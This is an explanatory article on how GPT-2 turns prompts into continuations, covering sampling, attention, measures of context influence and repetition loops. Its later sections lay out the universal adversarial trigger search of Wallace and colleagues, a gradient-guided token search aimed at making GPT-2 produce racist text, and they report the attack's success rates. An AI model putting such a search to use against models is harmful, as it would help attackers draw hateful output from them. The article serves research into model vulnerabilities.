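# Adversarial prompts, surrounding context and steering in GPT-2 style language models

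## How GPT-2 turns a prompt into a continuation

GPT-2 is a language model, a neural network that takes a text and computes how likely each possible next piece is. The AI company OpenAI announced it in February 2019. A user supplies some text, called the prompt, and GPT-2 extends it with a continuation. Researchers have since used GPT-2 to study how far an outsider can push the continuation in a chosen direction. Some searched for adversarial triggers, short strings that push a model towards one kind of output on many inputs. Others worked on steering, changing the output during generation without retraining the model or rewriting the prompt. Triggers and steering methods both act on the same few steps that GPT-2 uses to generate text.

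### One token at a time

GPT-2 processes and generates text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) describes a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, built from single bytes by merging sequences that occur often. A common word such as "dog" has its own token, while a rare word is split into several. Because any text can be encoded as bytes, GPT-2 can assign a probability to any string, so a search for triggers doesn't have to be limited to sensible English.

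The probability of a whole text X comes from the chain rule, which breaks it into one factor per token:

p(X) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given". Training adjusts the network to make this product high on a large body of real text. Generation uses the same factors one at a time. The network computes a distribution over the next token, a sampling routine draws one token from it and appends it to the text, and the network starts again on the longer text. This is called autoregressive generation. A drawn token becomes context like any other, and GPT-2 has no record of which words came from the user and which it produced. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) reports experiments that show one side effect, which is that each time a phrase repeats, the probability of another repetition goes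 up.

At every step the network outputs one logit per vocabulary entry, an unnormalised score that can be any real number. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

p(token i) = exp(uᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ)

Suppose the prompt is "I love my" and the vocabulary has only four entries. With invented logits, the distribution looks like this:

| Next token | Logit | Probability | Probability with k = 2 |
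| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| dog | 3 | 64.4% | 73.1% |
| cat | 2 | 23.7% | 26.9% |
| job | 1 | 8.7% | 0 |
| potato | 0 | 3.2% | 0 |

Only the differences between logits affect the token probabilities. Adding 1 to a token's logit multiplies its odds against every other token by about 2.72, whatever the starting values were.

The last column shows top-k sampling, which keeps the k most probable tokens, rescales their probabilities to sum to one and draws from those. Holtzman and colleagues tested two alternatives by having the second-largest GPT-2 continue a news story about unicorns. Beam search, which looks for high-probability sequences, kept repeating the name of a Mexican university, while sampling from the full distribution gave incoherent text. They attribute the incoherence to the tail of the distribution, tens of thousands of tokens that are each improbable but together are drawn often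 enough to disrupt a passage. Fan, Lewis and Dauphin (2018), in *Hierarchical Neural Story Generation*, had already used top-k sampling with k = 10 to generate stories. Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, used the same value for their steering experiments on GPT-2.

A fixed k fits some contexts badly. After "2 + 2 =", nearly all the probability is on one token, so k = 50 includes 49 wrong answers. After "I enjoy eating", dozens of foods are plausible, and k = 5 excludes most of them. Holtzman and colleagues proposed top-p, or nucleus, sampling as a remedy. It keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to some p, usually 0.9 to 0.95. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the source of both examples, lists top-p as today's common default. Many systems combine it with top-k.

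Temperature, the other common setting, is a number t by which the sampling routine divides every logit before the softmax. A t below 1 sharpens the distribution, and a t above 1 flattens it. Halving t in the example above raises the probability of "dog" from 64% to 86%. In an example from *Transformer Explainer* (2024), a teaching tool that runs GPT-2 live, the top candidate has a probability of 73% at a low temperature and 22% at a high one, where four other candidates are close behind.

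The same prompt can produce a different continuation each time it is sampled, so a single striking output proves little about a trigger or a steering method. Researchers have to count how often an effect appears across many samples and report the sampling settings k, p and t, because the count depends on them.

### From embedding to logits

GPT-2 is a transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models. Tracing the last token of the prompt, "my", through the smallest version shows how it computes the logits.

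The network looks up "my" in an embedding table, which holds a list of 768 numbers for each vocabulary entry, and adds a second list that encodes the token's position. The sum is the starting value of that position's residual stream, a vector that every layer reads and adds to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. At any depth, it equals the starting value plus everything that earlier layers have added.

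Each of the 12 layers then makes two additions. The attention block goes first, and it consists of several heads working in parallel. As Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out the computation, a head multiplies the stream at "my" by a learned matrix to get a query. From the streams at "I", "love" and "my" it computes, with other learned matrices, a key and a value for each. It compares the query q with every key k and takes a weighted sum of the values v:

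weight on position j = softmax over j of (q · kⱼ / √d)

output = Σⱼ weightⱼ × vⱼ

Here d is the length of the key. A final matrix maps the output back to the width of the stream, and the head adds the result to the stream at "my". The weights within a head sum to one, so putting more weight on one earlier token leaves less for the others. The feed-forward block then transforms what is already in the stream at "my", without reading from any other position.

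After the last layer, the network rescales the stream and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix to produce the 50,257 logits. Because each block only adds to the stream, Ferrando and colleagues can split each logit into a sum of contributions from the embedding, each head and each feed-forward block. For the same reason, adding another vector to the stream is a natural way to steer the model.

Attention, then, is the only step that moves anything between positions. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with a transformer that has no layers at all and unembeds each token straight after embedding it. The best such a model can do is learn which token tends to follow which: "Barack" would raise "Obama", and no earlier word could make any difference. In the full network earlier words do matter, but only through their keys and values. Dathathri and colleagues call the stored keys and values of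 all layers the history H and write one step of generation as

(output at t+1, H at t+1) = LM(x at t, H at t)

where x is the current token. Apart from that token, the past reaches the next prediction only through this key-value history. Nothing else carries over from one step to the next, neither a plan for the paragraph nor a record of what the user was after. The history is not even independent of the text: erase it, run the same tokens through the network again, and the same numbers come back.

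Information also flows only forward, because each position attends only to itself and earlier positions. Only the last position therefore has access to the whole input, as *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) notes for a much newer model. A string at the end of a prompt adds its own keys and values but cannot change those of the words before it. The heads at later positions then weigh both sets together. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) describes present large models with the same additions to a residual stream and the same softmax at the end, so this route from prompt to prediction has remained in use as model size and training have changed.

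### A model with nothing but text to continue

OpenAI trained GPT-2 on WebText, about 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. Radford and colleagues chose pages linked from Reddit posts with at least three "karma", the site's score for user approval, because they wanted pages that a person had found worth reading. They trained the model in four sizes, but the parameter counts in their paper were slightly wrong. OpenAI used corrected counts in its follow-up six months later, so the same model can appear in the literature under two names.

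| Parameters, 2019 paper | Corrected | Layers | Width of residual stream |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 117M | 124M | 12 | 768 |
| 345M | 355M | 24 | 1,024 |
| 762M | 774M | 36 | 1,280 |
| 1,542M | 1,558M | 48 | 1,600 |

All four have a window of 1,024 tokens. Text further back than that has no effect on the next token.

GPT-2 is a base model, which means OpenAI trained it only to predict the next token. It has no separate channel for instructions. A user's request, a pasted news article and a string planted by an attacker all arrive as tokens in one sequence, and nothing in the input marks which is a command, which is material to work on and which should be distrusted. Users can express their intent only as more text in that sequence.

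Radford and colleagues argue that a general system has to condition its output on the task as well as the input, and that ordinary text can specify both. To get a summary, they appended "TL;DR:" to a news article, because summaries often follow those characters on the web. Removing the hint lowered GPT-2's score by 6.4 points on ROUGE, which measures word overlap with a reference summary, so a few tokens at the end of a long article did change what the model produced. The summaries were still poor. GPT-2 scored 21.4 with the hint, while three sentences picked at random from the article scored 21.0.

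OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the post that announced GPT-2, calls the model "chameleon-like" because it adapts to the style and content of the text it starts from. It also adapts to false content. OpenAI's documentation, reproduced on Hugging Face's download page for the model, warns that models like GPT-2 "do not distinguish fact from fiction". GPT-2 assigns probabilities to possible continuations, and a likely continuation can be wrong. When asked who wrote *The Origin of Species*, the model gave "Charles Darwin" a probability of 83%. When asked for the largest US state by land mass, it gave the wrong answer, "California", a probability of 59%.

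Researchers still run such experiments on GPT-2, a model from 2019, because OpenAI released its weights, it is small enough to run in a web browser, and it had no safety training that could confound the results. Current commercial systems are also trained to follow instructions and refuse some requests, so a finding about GPT-2 is evidence about them only where that training has not changed the underlying behaviour.

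### Perplexity and KL divergence

Experiments on triggers and steering often report perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text. It is the exponential of the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually occurred. If a three-token text received probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/64, their geometric mean is 1/4, and the perplexity is the reciprocal of that mean, 4. A model guessing among four equally likely tokens each time would have the same perplexity. Radford and colleagues report that on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, perplexity fell from 37.5 for the smallest GPT-2 to 17.5 for the largest.

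Many researchers also use perplexity to check whether generated text is still fluent, but lower perplexity doesn't always mean better text. Holtzman and colleagues found that text from unrestricted sampling is incoherent and has higher perplexity than human writing. But repetitive text has lower perplexity than human writing, because the model predicts each repetition easily. They conclude that a good generation method should produce text with perplexity close to that of human writing, not below it. A steering method that lowers perplexity may therefore have made the text duller.

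KL divergence, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution differs from another. For a new distribution q and an original p it is

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(x) × ln( q(x) / p(x) )

and it equals zero only when the two are identical. Go back to "I love my" and suppose that some outside control adds 2 to the logit of "job". The probabilities become 41% for "dog", 15% for "cat", 41% for "job" and 2% for "potato", and the divergence of the new distribution from the old one is 0.38. Swapping q and p gives 0.27, so the order matters. Dathathri and colleagues put this quantity to work as a brake: while they push GPT-2 towards a topic or a sentiment, they also penalise the divergence between the steered distribution and the one GPT-2 would have produced unsteered.

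## What it means for context to dominate a continuation

KL divergence compares two next-token distributions, so it can also measure how much any piece of a prompt matters. Run the model once on the whole prompt and once with a segment s cut out, then compare the two results:

influence of s = KL( p(next | whole prompt) ‖ p(next | prompt without s) )

A segment of the prompt, which can be a word, a sentence or a planted string, dominates when removing it changes the distribution over continuations far more than removing any other segment. Sometimes no single segment has that effect, but the prompt as a whole still leaves few likely continuations. The context as a whole then dominates, and inserting a short string will change little.

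In an invented example, the prompt "The hotel was filthy. Breakfast was cold. I will" has only two possible next words, "never" and "definitely".

| Text removed | "never" | "definitely" | Influence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 90% | 10% | |
| "The hotel was filthy." | 85% | 15% | 0.011 |
| "Breakfast was cold." | 88% | 12% | 0.002 |
| Both sentences | 30% | 70% | 0.79 |

Each complaint looks unimportant when removed alone because the other one is still there, but together they account for nearly all of the prediction. A study that removes only one word at a time will therefore underestimate the effect of any context whose parts repeat each other, so it has to remove groups of words as well.

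The formula covers a single token. For a longer continuation, the total divergence is the sum of the divergences at each step, averaged over the texts that the model would generate with s in place.

Other researchers use similar measures. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) defines a persuasion score, which measures how much adding a context changes the model's distribution over answers and is zero when the distribution stays the same. *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models* (2026) looks only at whether the model picks a feminine pronoun, and averages the KL divergence between answers with and without a given context over many sentence templates.

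### Recency, copying and obedience

The last few words of a prompt nearly always matter, because grammar depends on them, but distance alone doesn't determine influence. *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* (2026) tests this on reasoning text generated by Qwen-3.5-4B, a small current model. The experiment removes one earlier word at a time and measures the shift in the model's prediction with Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL divergence. The curves have isolated spikes, and some of the largest come from words far back. The published curves cover only two target words, so they don't show how common this pattern is.

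Copying is narrower than dominance. When a model repeats a name from the first paragraph, that paragraph clearly influences the text at that point. But a headline can make the model write everything after it as newspaper prose, even if none of the headline's words appear again.

For a model to follow an instruction, the instruction must shift its output in the direction the user asked for. Suppose a user writes "Don't mention elephants" and GPT-2, being a base model, becomes more likely to produce the word "elephant". The instruction has a large influence by the KL measure, but in the wrong direction. In *How Persuasive is Your Context?*, Nguyen, Du and colleagues (2025) account for direction by choosing a target distribution over answers and measuring how far the context moves the model's original answers towards it. In one of their examples, the model is prompted to pretend that Austria's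 official language is Tagalog. If the target puts all its weight on "Tagalog", a context that only scrambled the answers would score low, however large the change.

### A prompt as evidence about the document

Why would a dozen unremarkable words outweigh a striking phrase? One explanation starts from the training data. GPT-2 learned from web pages, and web pages come in kinds, such as news reports, recipes and forum rants. Predicting the next word of a page is easier for a model that has narrowed down which kind it is. The prompt then counts as evidence about the type of document:

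p(next | prompt) = Σ over types p(type | prompt) × p(next | type, prompt)

In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) developed a theory of this sort, in which a hidden concept lies behind each document. They trained transformers and LSTMs, an older kind of network, on a small artificial dataset generated from such concepts. Both learned to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. So next-token training can produce this kind of inference, at least on data built this way, though web text may not divide so neatly into hidden concepts.

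The first factor in the sum follows Bayes' rule. The odds of one type against another after reading some text equal the odds beforehand multiplied by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the text under the first type divided by its probability under the second.

In this invented example, a text is either a hostile rant or a news report, and the odds of a rant are 1 to 99 before any tokens appear. The text starts with six trigger tokens, each five times as likely in a rant as in news. Twelve ordinary tokens follow, each twice as likely in news as in a rant.

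| Text so far | Odds of rant to news | Probability of a rant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| 6 trigger tokens | 158 to 1 | 99.4% |
| and 7 ordinary tokens | 1.2 to 1 | 55% |
| and 8 ordinary tokens | 0.62 to 1 | 38% |
| and 12 ordinary tokens | 0.039 to 1 | 3.7% |

Each trigger token is stronger evidence than each ordinary one, but there are enough ordinary tokens to tip the odds the other way. The calculation is easier to follow in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of two probabilities, because independent pieces of evidence add. The starting odds contribute −4.60, the trigger +9.66 and the ordinary text −8.32, for a total of −3.26.

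Suppose a certain insult has a 20% chance of coming next in a rant and a 0.1% chance in a news report. Its probability is 19.9% after the trigger alone and 0.84% after all eighteen tokens. With the ordinary tokens and no trigger, it would be about 0.1%. So even when the surrounding context outweighs the trigger, the trigger can still make a bad word about eight times as likely, which matters to anyone who samples thousands of continuations.

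The example treats the tokens as independent, but the evidence from real words overlaps. After "The prime minister", the word "announced" adds little to the case for a news report. If the twelve ordinary tokens carried only as much evidence as five independent ones, the trigger would outweigh them and the probability of a rant would end at 83%. Trigger tokens aren't independent either. Adversarial triggers like those that Wallace and colleagues published in 2019 come from a search that picks tokens to work together, so each token may provide little evidence on its own. The multiplication also ignores word order, which affects a transformer's predictions, and assumes that a document keeps one type throughout, although a news report can quote a rant.

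Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, measured how evidence from context accumulates in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They gave the model up to 128 questions with answers in the voice of a persona, such as a psychopath, and recorded the probability that it would answer the next question in the same voice. The probability rose slowly, then quickly around 50%, then levelled off, as Bayes' rule predicts when the log-odds keep climbing. But the evidence from N examples grew as N raised to a power below one. If that power were a half, four times as many examples would contribute only twice the log-odds. Their equation, which also has a term for steering vectors, gave predictions that correlated at 0.98 with the model's probabilities on held-out data. The experiments used whole question-and-answer pairs and an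 instruction-trained model, so the exact curve may not carry over to single tokens in GPT-2, but evidence there probably also grows more slowly than the number of tokens.

### Which parts of ordinary text matter

Most studies of how models use context measure loss, the logarithm of perplexity. If the next word were sampled from the model's own full-context distribution, the expected rise in loss after cutting a segment would equal the KL influence defined above. On human text the two are only approximately equal, but the same segments should be important by both measures.

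Khandelwal, He and colleagues (2018), in *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away*, tested LSTM language models, which store information about earlier text in a running state. They altered the context given to trained models at test time, using news articles from the Penn Treebank and Wikipedia articles. Context beyond about 150 tokens on the news text and 250 on Wikipedia improved perplexity by only about 1%. Local word order mattered mainly within the latest 20 tokens, about a sentence. Shuffling all the words more than 50 tokens back made no difference, but replacing them with random text from the training set did. The models evidently retained rough information about which distant words had occurred, but not their order.

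The kind of word in the context also made a large difference. Removing nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs from everything more than five tokens back raised perplexity by about 65%, while removing the same number of words at random raised it by 17%. How much context helped also depended on the word being predicted. The models relied on roughly the last ten tokens to predict a determiner such as "the", while more than 200 tokens helped them predict rare words.

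Transformers can attend directly to any earlier position, so they might have used distant text more precisely. O'Connor and Andreas (2021), in *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?*, trained models with the GPT-2 architecture from scratch on 103 million words of Wikipedia. They put 512 tokens of altered context in front of ordinary text and computed how much of the benefit of those extra tokens the alteration destroyed:

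share lost = (loss with altered context − loss with full context) / (loss without the extra context − loss with full context)

A share of 0 means the alteration did no harm, and a share of 1 means the altered context was no better than having no context. The share is reported separately for the first 256 tokens after the altered passage and for the next 256.

| Alteration of the distant context | Lost over the first 256 tokens | Lost over the next 256 |
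| --- | --- | --- |
| Shuffle all words | 41% | 84% |
| Shuffle words within groups of three | 14% | 41% |
| Shuffle whole sentences | 17% | 14% |
| Keep only named entities and quantities | 39% | 31% |
| Replace with earlier text from the same article | 55% | 69% |

Deleting everything except nouns removed only 20% of the benefit over the first 256 tokens, and deleting everything except nouns and verbs removed 13%. The abstract gives "less than 15%" for the noun-only version, which contradicts the 20% figure. Over the later tokens, models trained on content words alone predicted slightly better than models with the full text. O'Connor and Andreas suspect that the shorter context gave the model less to overfit.

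The last row of the table fits poorly with a crude form of the document-type view. Earlier text from the same article has the same topic and much the same style, yet it preserved less than half of the benefit. The particular words in the passage mattered, and so did which words were near each other. Any "type" that explains the predictions therefore has to be much more specific than "Wikipedia article about a crater".

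These percentages are also shares of a small gain, since extending the context from 256 to 768 tokens lowered perplexity by only about 4%. Predicting an average word therefore depends mostly on nearer text. O'Connor and Andreas trained a new model for each alteration to find out what information the altered text still contained. When they instead altered the context of a model that was already trained, deleting words harmed its predictions considerably more. Triggers are also given to a trained model that was not trained on them, so the test without retraining is the closer comparison. By that test, unusual input can have a large influence even when it carries little information about what comes next.

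### Toxic prompts and toxic continuations

An average over Wikipedia gives little information about the outputs that people worry about. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) built *RealToxicityPrompts*, a dataset for measuring how often a language model produces toxic text and how far that depends on the prompt. They took about 100,000 sentences from web pages linked on Reddit, with 25,000 from each of four bands of toxicity, and used the first half of each sentence, about 12 tokens, as a prompt. They counted a text as toxic if Perspective API, a commercial classifier, estimated a probability of at least 0.5 that a reader would find it rude or disrespectful. For each prompt, they sampled 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens from the smallest GPT-2, using nucleus sampling with p = 0.9.

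| Prompt | Chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 | Average score of the worst continuation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| Non-toxic | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| Toxic | 0.88 | 0.75 |

The toxicity of a dozen tokens thus strongly predicts what GPT-2 generates next. If all toxic prompts were equally likely to produce toxic text, only about 8% of their continuations, not 88%, would need to be toxic to give the 0.88 figure. Under the same assumption, the share for non-toxic prompts would be 2.6%.

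In the original human sentences, the toxicity of the two halves had a correlation of −0.08, because toxic language usually appeared in only one half. Sampling explains some of this difference from GPT-2, so the difference is only limited evidence that GPT-2 follows a hostile opening more closely than people do. Half of the sentences were toxic as a whole but only 22% of the prompts were, so at least a quarter of all the sentences must start mildly and become toxic later. *GLaM* (2021), which repeated the test on a much larger model, attributes the high toxicity of human continuations after mild prompts to this sampling. The larger model's continuations closely tracked the toxicity of the prompt, which the paper connects with a frequent observation that large models are sometimes too strongly influenced by their prompts.

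Gehman and colleagues also found, in two models, that a prompt of a dozen tokens influenced the output more than a control token whose meaning the model had learned in training. The first model, CTRL, has 1.63 billion parameters and starts each text with a token that names the kind of source. With only its Wikipedia token, CTRL generated much less toxic text than the other models. After prompts from the dataset, this advantage almost disappeared, and its chance of at least one toxic continuation was 0.82 for toxic prompts and 0.44 for the rest. The second model was GPT-2, which they trained further with a "nontoxic" label. Putting that label before each prompt reduced the chance for toxic prompts only from 0.88 to 0.84.

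A few words in the right place can strongly affect what follows. The researchers found 327 prompts that drew at least one continuation with a toxicity score of 0.9 or higher from every model they tested, including versions of GPT-2 they had tried to detoxify. Many of the prompts were toxic themselves. The innocuous ones tended to contain an opening quotation mark or the start of a set phrase, such as "full of", where only a few next words are common and some of those are rude. All of these numbers depend on Perspective API, which overestimates toxicity in text that mentions minorities. The researchers' own judgements of 100 GPT-2 continuations agreed with it 80% of the time.

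### When the output becomes the context

Since GPT-2 treats its own output like any other text, what it has already generated can dominate the rest of a continuation and make it repeat the same phrase. Holtzman and colleagues measured this by generating 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens with the second-largest GPT-2, counting a loop when a passage ended with a phrase occurring at least three times in a row. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, ended in a loop 73.66% of the time. Beam search with 16 candidates did so 28.94% of the time and nucleus sampling with p = 0.95 only 0.36%, while the rate in human text was 0.28%. Sampling does not always prevent loops, since top-k sampling with k = 40 and a temperature of 0.7 still produced them in 8.86% of passages.

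Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, measured the feedback in a 750-million-parameter transformer trained on Wikipedia. They repeated a sentence up to 100 times in the context and recorded the probability of each of its tokens at each repetition. For example, they compared the probability of "oranges" after "I love" with its probability after "I love oranges . I love". A single earlier copy raised the probability of more than 90% of tokens, and further copies raised it more until it levelled off. The effect appeared even for sentences of random tokens, so familiarity with the sentence can't be the whole cause. It was stronger for sentences that were probable to begin with, which are the kind that greedy decoding produces.

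Loops are a hard case for the definition of influence. Once the repeated sentence's probability has levelled off, deleting one copy changes almost nothing, so each copy gets an influence near zero, even though deleting all but one would bring the probability back down. Two sentences caused the same problem in the hotel example, and the solution is again to treat them as one segment, which here means the whole run of copies. That segment clearly dominates, and the user's original request has little effect by then. Xu and colleagues note that the repetition stops once sampling produces a sentence that starts differently, because the new words no longer match the earlier copies.

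Researchers still disagree about the root cause of looping. Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, found that models loop more when their training data contain more repetition, and that blocking attention to repeated words during training greatly reduces looping. Xu and colleagues got a similar result by training their model to lower the probability of a sentence each time it recurs, which cut the share of duplicate sentences under greedy decoding from 14.5% to 2.85%. Both results suggest that models learn self-reinforcement from data and can partly unlearn it. *DharmaOCR* (2026), which is about small models that read scanned documents, still treats loops as an open problem and argues that decoding alone doesn't explain them.

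### Copying by induction heads

Part of the mechanism behind such copying is in the attention heads. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied induction heads, which continue patterns from earlier in the text. If the context contains token A followed by token B, and A then appears again, an induction head raises the logit of B. This takes two heads in different layers. The earlier head writes into each position's residual stream which token came just before it. At the second A, the later head uses this information to attend to the position right after the first A, and copies B from there to the output. The rule doesn't depend on what A and B are, so it works for random tokens, which is consistent with the loops that Xu and colleagues got from random sentences.

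An induction head can make two earlier words decisive. In an example from Olsson and colleagues, the opening of *Harry Potter* mentions "Mrs Dursley" twice before the first "Mrs Potter". When predicting the word after "Mrs" in "Mrs Potter", a model with induction heads gives "Dursley" more probability than it did before the heads formed, so it predicts the real text worse. Removing the two earlier mentions should change this prediction far more than removing most other words in the paragraph, however many sentences lie in between. Induction heads may also cause some of the isolated spikes in the Qwen-3.5-4B curves, though nobody has checked.

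Olsson and colleagues studied how much of a transformer's use of context comes from induction heads. They compared the loss at the 500th token of a text with the loss at the 50th. The difference settled at about 0.4, so the later token gets roughly 1.5 times the probability on average. In models with at least two layers, most of this gain appeared abruptly early in training, when induction heads formed. One-layer models can't form these heads and gained little until the researchers altered the attention keys to include the previous token. Removing the heads from small attention-only models eliminated nearly all of the gain. The researchers acknowledge that their evidence for large models is only correlational. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) adds causal evidence from widely used larger models. Blocking just the induction pattern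 of attention hurt these models' ability to learn from examples in the prompt about as much as removing the heads.

Later work distinguishes copying tokens from copying meaning. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found a second kind of induction head that copies whole words or concepts and contributes to tasks such as translating a word. When they disabled the token-level heads, models that would otherwise have repeated a passage verbatim paraphrased it instead, so the earlier text still determined what the continuation was about.

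## Adversarial triggers and what they did to GPT-2

A hostile opening or a repeated sentence shapes a continuation because GPT-2 has learned what tends to follow such text. Strings that resemble nothing in ordinary writing can have an equally strong effect. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) found such strings by computer search in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*. They wanted each string to be universal, pushing a model towards a chosen output whatever input came with it. Finding one requires access to the model's internals, but anyone can use it afterwards.

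### The search

For a trigger a and a model f, the search tries to minimise

average over inputs t of L( target, f(a; t) )

where "a; t" is the trigger followed by the input, and the loss L is low when the model produces what the attacker wants. In the simplest case f is a classifier of film reviews, the inputs are positive reviews and the target is the label "negative". Averaging over inputs makes the trigger universal, since a string that works on one review and fails on the rest scores badly.

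Six tokens from GPT-2's vocabulary can form about 1.6 × 10²⁸ sequences, far too many to try. Even testing every replacement for a single token would take 50,257 runs of the model per batch of inputs. Wallace and colleagues therefore estimate the effect of each replacement first, with a method adapted from HotFlip, an earlier attack on text classifiers. If the current token has embedding e and the replacement has embedding e′, then

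estimated change in loss = (e′ − e) · g

Here g is the gradient of the loss, averaged over the batch. It lists how fast the loss rises as each number in the embedding increases. One backward pass gives g for every position in the trigger, and ranking the whole vocabulary at each position then takes only one dot product per token.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that embeddings have two entries, the current token is at (1, 0) and g is (0.5, −2).

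| Replacement | Embedding | Estimated change | Actual change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| tree | (1, 1) | −2.0 | −0.3 |
| blue | (3, 1) | −1.0 | −0.8 |
| of | (0, −1) | +1.5 | |

The estimate is linear, so it is accurate only for small steps, but another token's embedding can be far away. The search therefore uses the estimate only to shortlist k candidates, then runs the model on each. With k = 2, it would pick "blue", although "tree" had the better estimate.

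A beam search combines the choices at different positions. It goes through the trigger from left to right, tries the k candidates at each position, and keeps the b sequences with the lowest loss. The whole procedure then repeats on new batches until the trigger stops changing. A larger b helped a lot in attacks on question-answering models but hardly at all in attacks on classifiers. For GPT-2, Wallace and colleagues started from six copies of "a" and used k = 100 and b = 1, keeping only the best sequence at each step. They had limited computing power and expected larger values to work better. Restarting the search from different random triggers led to similar losses, so many different strings can work.

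A language model has no label to attack, and a good one will fit its continuation to whatever the user typed, so no single target sentence could work for every input. Wallace and colleagues aimed at a kind of content instead. They chose racist text and minimised

average over targets y and inputs t of Σᵢ log( 1 − p(yᵢ | a, t, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁) )

Each term falls as GPT-2 gives more probability to the next token of a racist text. The usual training loss, −log p, also falls, but at a different rate. A small increase in a target token's logit lowers the usual loss at a rate of 1 − p and this one at a rate of p. For a target token with a probability of 1%, those rates are 0.99 and 0.01. The formula therefore gives more weight to target tokens that are already likely under GPT-2, which suits an attack that needs the right kind of text rather than a particular sentence.

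The first experiments used racist tweets as targets and non-racist tweets as inputs. Later experiments used thirty hand-written racist statements, with an average length of ten, and no user inputs, which worked about as well. This simplified the search but removed the averaging over inputs, so a trigger found this way is optimised to appear directly before the target text. The paper doesn't specify which setup produced the trigger it reports.

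### Results on GPT-2

The search returned six tokens for the smallest GPT-2, which the paper calls the 117M model. The tokens are a jumble of capitalised and run-together fragments, followed by a plural noun for Black people. Wallace and colleagues used this string as the whole prompt, drew 100 continuations by top-k sampling with k = 10, and labelled each one by hand. They did the same with the next larger model, which they had not used in the search.

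| Prompt | Model | Explicitly racist | Racial or offensive in any way |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole trigger | 117M | 63% | 98% |
| Whole trigger | 345M | 58% | 97% |
| Last word only | 117M | 2% | |

Many of the continuations were rants, and some threatened violence. The trigger's last word had almost no effect alone, so it can't explain this. Replacing that word with the name of another ethnic or religious group still produced what Wallace and colleagues call "egregious outputs".

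With 100 samples, the 95% confidence intervals are roughly 53% to 72% for the smaller model and 48% to 67% for the larger, so the results don't show that the larger model resisted the trigger any better. The gap between 63% and 2% is far too wide to be due to chance, but the researchers labelled all the samples themselves. They describe such judgements as highly subjective and don't report checking whether raters agreed. The detailed shares for the 117M model also add up to 110%, so at least one of them is wrong. The 98% figure comes from subtracting the 2% of samples labelled neither racial nor offensive from 100%.

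The paper reports only one GPT-2 trigger, aimed at one kind of target. Dathathri and colleagues later measured a toxicity rate of 63.6% over ten triggers, so the original trigger's success was probably not a fluke. A bigger weakness is that every sample the paper counted came from a prompt containing only the trigger. The abstract claims that GPT-2 produces racist text "even when conditioned on non-racial contexts", but the paper supports this with only a few sample outputs and no count.

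### Closeness to the target text

Wallace and colleagues could explain some of their triggers for classifiers. They attacked models that judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Adding the word "nobody" made one model label 99.43% of the pairs in which the second sentence did follow from the first as contradictions. "Nobody" is the word most strongly associated with contradiction in the training data, so the model had learned to treat it as a shortcut, and the search found that shortcut. They had no such explanation for the GPT-2 triggers, which they called nonsensical.

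Subhash, Bialas and colleagues (2023), in *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?*, proposed a geometric explanation. They suggest that the trigger falls in the region of GPT-2's internal space that racist text occupies, so the model continues as if it had read racist text. To test this, they ran ten groups of sentences through the smallest GPT-2 and averaged the final-layer vectors of each sentence into one list of 768 numbers. They then compressed these lists into fewer dimensions with UMAP, a method that tries to keep neighbouring points together. In compressed spaces of 3 to 250 dimensions, the trigger and three variants of it were on average closest to the target statements and to other racist text.

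The trigger was further from another group, positive sentences about Black people, so sharing a word with the target text is not enough to explain the result. Style might explain part of it, because ChatGPT wrote the positive sentences and they probably read nothing like a rant.

Two other triggers fitted the idea less well. One, from earlier work by Heidenreich and Williams, promoted the flat Earth theory. Subhash and colleagues made the other to produce anti-vaccination text. Each was close to its target text but also to sentences that argued the opposite, and some of the continuations supported vaccination or rejected the flat Earth. For these two triggers, position in the space seems to reflect the topic rather than the side taken.

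Using the final layer is also a problem because GPT-2 computes its logits from that layer's vector, so texts with similar vectors get similar predictions. Finding that a trigger is close to racist text in this layer is nearly the same as finding that it leads to racist continuations, which was already known. Distances in earlier layers would be more informative, and Subhash and colleagues list them as future work. They also warn that compressing the vectors may give an incomplete picture.

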